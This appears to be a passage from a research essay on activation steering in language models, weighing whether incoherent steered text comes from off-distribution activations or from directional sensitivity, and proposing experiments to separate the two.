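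The experiment shows that straight paths can be poor edits, but a linear response could produce the same failures. Suppose each day had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and the model scored each day by how far the activation extended in that direction. Moving straight from Monday to Thursday would lower Monday's score and raise Thursday's without raising Tuesday's or Wednesday's. Halfway along, Monday and Thursday would each have half their usual score, so an unrelated word could score highest even if no layer responded abnormally to the unnatural activation. The experiment also measured one-word answers, while complaints about incoherent steering mostly concern longer text.

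Being strictly off-distribution can't be sufficient for incoherence, because the theorem of Mishra and colleagues applies to successful steering too. Distance alone doesn't predict the damage either. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that a random vector points almost entirely out of the set of natural activations, yet does less damage than a concept vector of the same length. Azizi and colleagues improved steering by removing sharp directions from the vector, although this barely changed it. These results suggest that sensitivity to particular directions matters at least as much as how far the activation moves.

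Very strong steering may still do damage because it pushes activations off-distribution, but researchers haven't separated this explanation from high sensitivity at natural activations. They could compare an edit that stays within the set of natural activations with one that leaves it, with strengths chosen so that the Jacobians at the unedited activation predict the same change in the output. If sensitivity at natural activations is the cause, both edits should damage the text equally. If the unnatural state is the cause, the edit that leaves the set should do more damage than predicted, and this excess should grow with strength.

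Another test would clamp later neurons to their natural ranges while a strongly steered model generates text. If the text became coherent again but kept the intended behaviour, out-of-range activity would be a likely cause of the incoherence. Clamping could also help by weakening the intervention, so the test should include a weaker steering vector that changes the output as much as the clamped intervention does.
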